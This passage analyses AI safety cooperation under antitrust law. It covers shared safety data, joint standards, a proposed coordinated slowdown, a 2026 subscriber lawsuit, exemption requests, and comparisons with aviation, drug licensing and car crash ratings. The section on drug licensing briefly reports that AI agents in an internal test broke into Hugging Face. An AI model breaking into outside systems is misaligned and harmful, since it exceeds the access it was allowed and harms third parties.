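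Sharing safety data is normally judged under the rule of reason and usually carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI. Sharing technical facts, such as how an attack works, is less risky than sharing commercial ones, such as prices, costs and plans. A developer can tell its competitors about a newly found flaw, but telling them when it will release its next model is riskier.

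Joint standards also get the rule of reason, and the main danger is that established companies use them to shut others out. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes in its model code. The proposal to allow them failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could face an antitrust suit. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an antitrust expert on a panel about AI agreements warned of a long history of industries setting such standards "under color of safety justifications".

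AI standards could have a similar effect through their cost alone. If Anthropic is paying Accenture $200 million a year, that is about 0.25% of its annualised revenue of $81 billion. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would have to spend half of it on the same service. An evaluator would presumably charge a smaller company less, but some costs, such as secure access and specialist staff, don't shrink in proportion.

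A coordinated pause is much harder to defend, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output. Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety threshold, and all of them would stop similar work until they had fixed the problem. He thinks this could be the most useful form of cooperation and the one most likely to break the law. Holland & Knight adds that the wording matters, because a promise to slow down together would look very different in court from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

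An AI pause might fail even under the rule of reason, because its main purpose is to protect people who aren't customers, and a court might refuse to count that benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an agreement among engineers not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court refused to consider this argument and said that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts thinks the decision arguably stops courts from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefit.

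The details of an agreement could matter here. Amodei's second proposal is that developers in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. That is similar to the vaccine makers' pledge in 2020, when nine companies agreed on the evidence they needed but each kept its own schedule. But Amodei also suggests limits on computing power, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. These limits are closer to what the government accused the carmakers of.

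OpenAI's charter contains a promise that might cause trouble under competition law. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but would probably need the competitor's agreement to assist it.

Axios rightly calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them may be better off slowing down together while each loses by slowing down alone. That doesn't show that a joint slowdown would be good for anybody else. Two petrol stations on the same road face the same dilemma, since both would earn more if both charged higher prices, and competition law exists partly to stop them from agreeing to do so. The case for a pause has to rest on the harm it would prevent to outsiders.

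### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down together, which in their view would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They say the agreement took shape when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei on the day he published, and they also cite the July petition.

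Since a 2007 Supreme Court case about telephone companies, courts have required more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement, and praising an essay is very different from accepting its terms. Altman did say openly that he agreed with Amodei, but companies that secretly coordinate don't usually announce it. The petition is weaker evidence because employees signed it, and competitors are generally allowed to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

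The AI subscribers would also have to show that better models would otherwise have come out sooner. A federal judge rejected consumers' claims over Google's search agreements in 2026 because the consumers offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes another dismissal, in a case that closely resembles the smog case. Michigan had accused oil companies of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy, and the judge found most of the harms the state listed, such as higher insurance premiums, too indirect.

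Even a weak case can frighten companies, because a successful antitrust plaintiff normally collects three times the damage. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month and a court finds that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 10% less. Each subscriber would have lost $24, for a total of $480 million. The companies would owe three times that, $1.44 billion, and any one of them could have to pay it all.

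### Would an exemption help?

Amodei asked the government for what he called a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). That much bigger request makes critics' distrust of the smaller one understandable. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

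Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms have since questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

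Competition enforcers have been sceptical too. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine work on safety and security needed no exemption because it was already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition itself reduces the risk from AI.

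In November the Chamber of Commerce published the views of its experts, most of whom also opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against withdrawing them. In March 2026 the department's antitrust division said it was working on clearer guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*).

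Guidance would probably be enough for sharing data and running joint tests, but it wouldn't be enough for a pause, because it binds only the agencies and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead proposes changing a law that protects joint research. Under that law, courts apply the rule of reason, and companies that register their project pay only actual damages, which would cut the bill in the example above to $480 million. The law doesn't cover agreements to limit output, but Felstead would extend it to those that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review.

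That proposal's time limit and public review are sensible, because the smog agreement could not have survived them. But the proposal still relies on someone in government being able to tell whether a danger justifies stopping, and a government that could do that could order the pause. Amodei himself wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to slow development, because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

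### Copying the airlines

The best-known proposal to copy aviation is in Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (The Conversation, 2025). He argues that AI companies are working on safety separately and mostly reacting to mistakes, as airlines once did. Aviation improved when analysts began studying data from ordinary flights instead of waiting for crashes. For example, they can now notice that pilots are approaching a particular runway too fast before an accident happens there. Higgins proposes an AI body that would look for similar patterns in data from AI systems.

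The 2022 World Economic Forum article proposed licences for the people who build and use AI, and training for AI staff comparable to that of flight crews. In 1978 an airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing 10 people, after the crew failed to make the captain understand how little was left. Airlines then taught crews to speak up and captains to listen.

Higgins credits aviation's success both to sharing data and to a decision not to compete on safety. But carmakers share data and still compete on safety, and AI developers could do the same. If they also stopped comparing their models' safety in public, customers would lose some of the little evidence they have, and a developer that had fallen behind would be under less pressure to catch up.

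Sharing the data would also be harder than in aviation. A flight recorder records speed and altitude, but the records of an AI system contain people's private conversations and companies' code. Someone would have to remove those details first, which might also remove the information that shows why an incident was dangerous.

### Copying drug licensing

In a 2017 article, "An FDA for Algorithms", the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed that the government license the most capable models, with the power to withdraw a licence, and the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-style safety review before wide release. Licensing would remove much of the reward for rushing and would also protect people who never use AI.

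The strongest objection is that an AI model, unlike a drug, can harm the public while it is still in the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and most of them used a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A licence to sell would have come too late to prevent this, so the government would have to license training and testing as well, as it licenses nuclear reactors before they start up.

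A drug trial also has a fairly clear question, such as whether a pill prevents migraines without causing strokes. Nobody can test everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Licensing might work better for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where testers know what to look for. Ferguson's complaint about moats applies too, since a licence that costs hundreds of millions of dollars would favour the companies that already have one.

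### Copying car ratings, and the new audit laws

Gray Swan's Zico Kolter hopes that public ratings will do for AI what crash tests did for cars. Anthropic used Gray Swan's test to advertise Opus 4.5, which shows that developers will quote a good result. Ratings don't require an antitrust exemption or trust between developers.

As with cars, ratings mostly improve the kinds of safety that buyers will pay for, so they would probably do much more to make models resist prompt injection than to make them less useful to terrorists.

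Governments are beginning to require some of the evidence that a good rating would need. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million. This ban is weaker than the FDA's rule on safety claims, because the state has to show that a statement was false, whereas a drugmaker must have evidence before making a claim.

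The audit laws that California and Illinois adopted in 2026 go further, because an outsider checks what the developer has written. How much this helps customers depends on what the auditors publish. If they publish only that a company passed, every large developer will probably pass, and customers will learn no more from the audit than from an airline's licence. If they grade companies in private, as INPO grades nuclear plants, executives may feel pressure, but customers won't see the grades. Publishing grades based on the same criteria for every company would come closest to making safety observable.

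Congress may change these laws. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations. The original bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline on 19 November that would set a federal minimum and generally let states keep laws at least as protective. Under that version, a state could still ask its auditors to publish more than federal law required.
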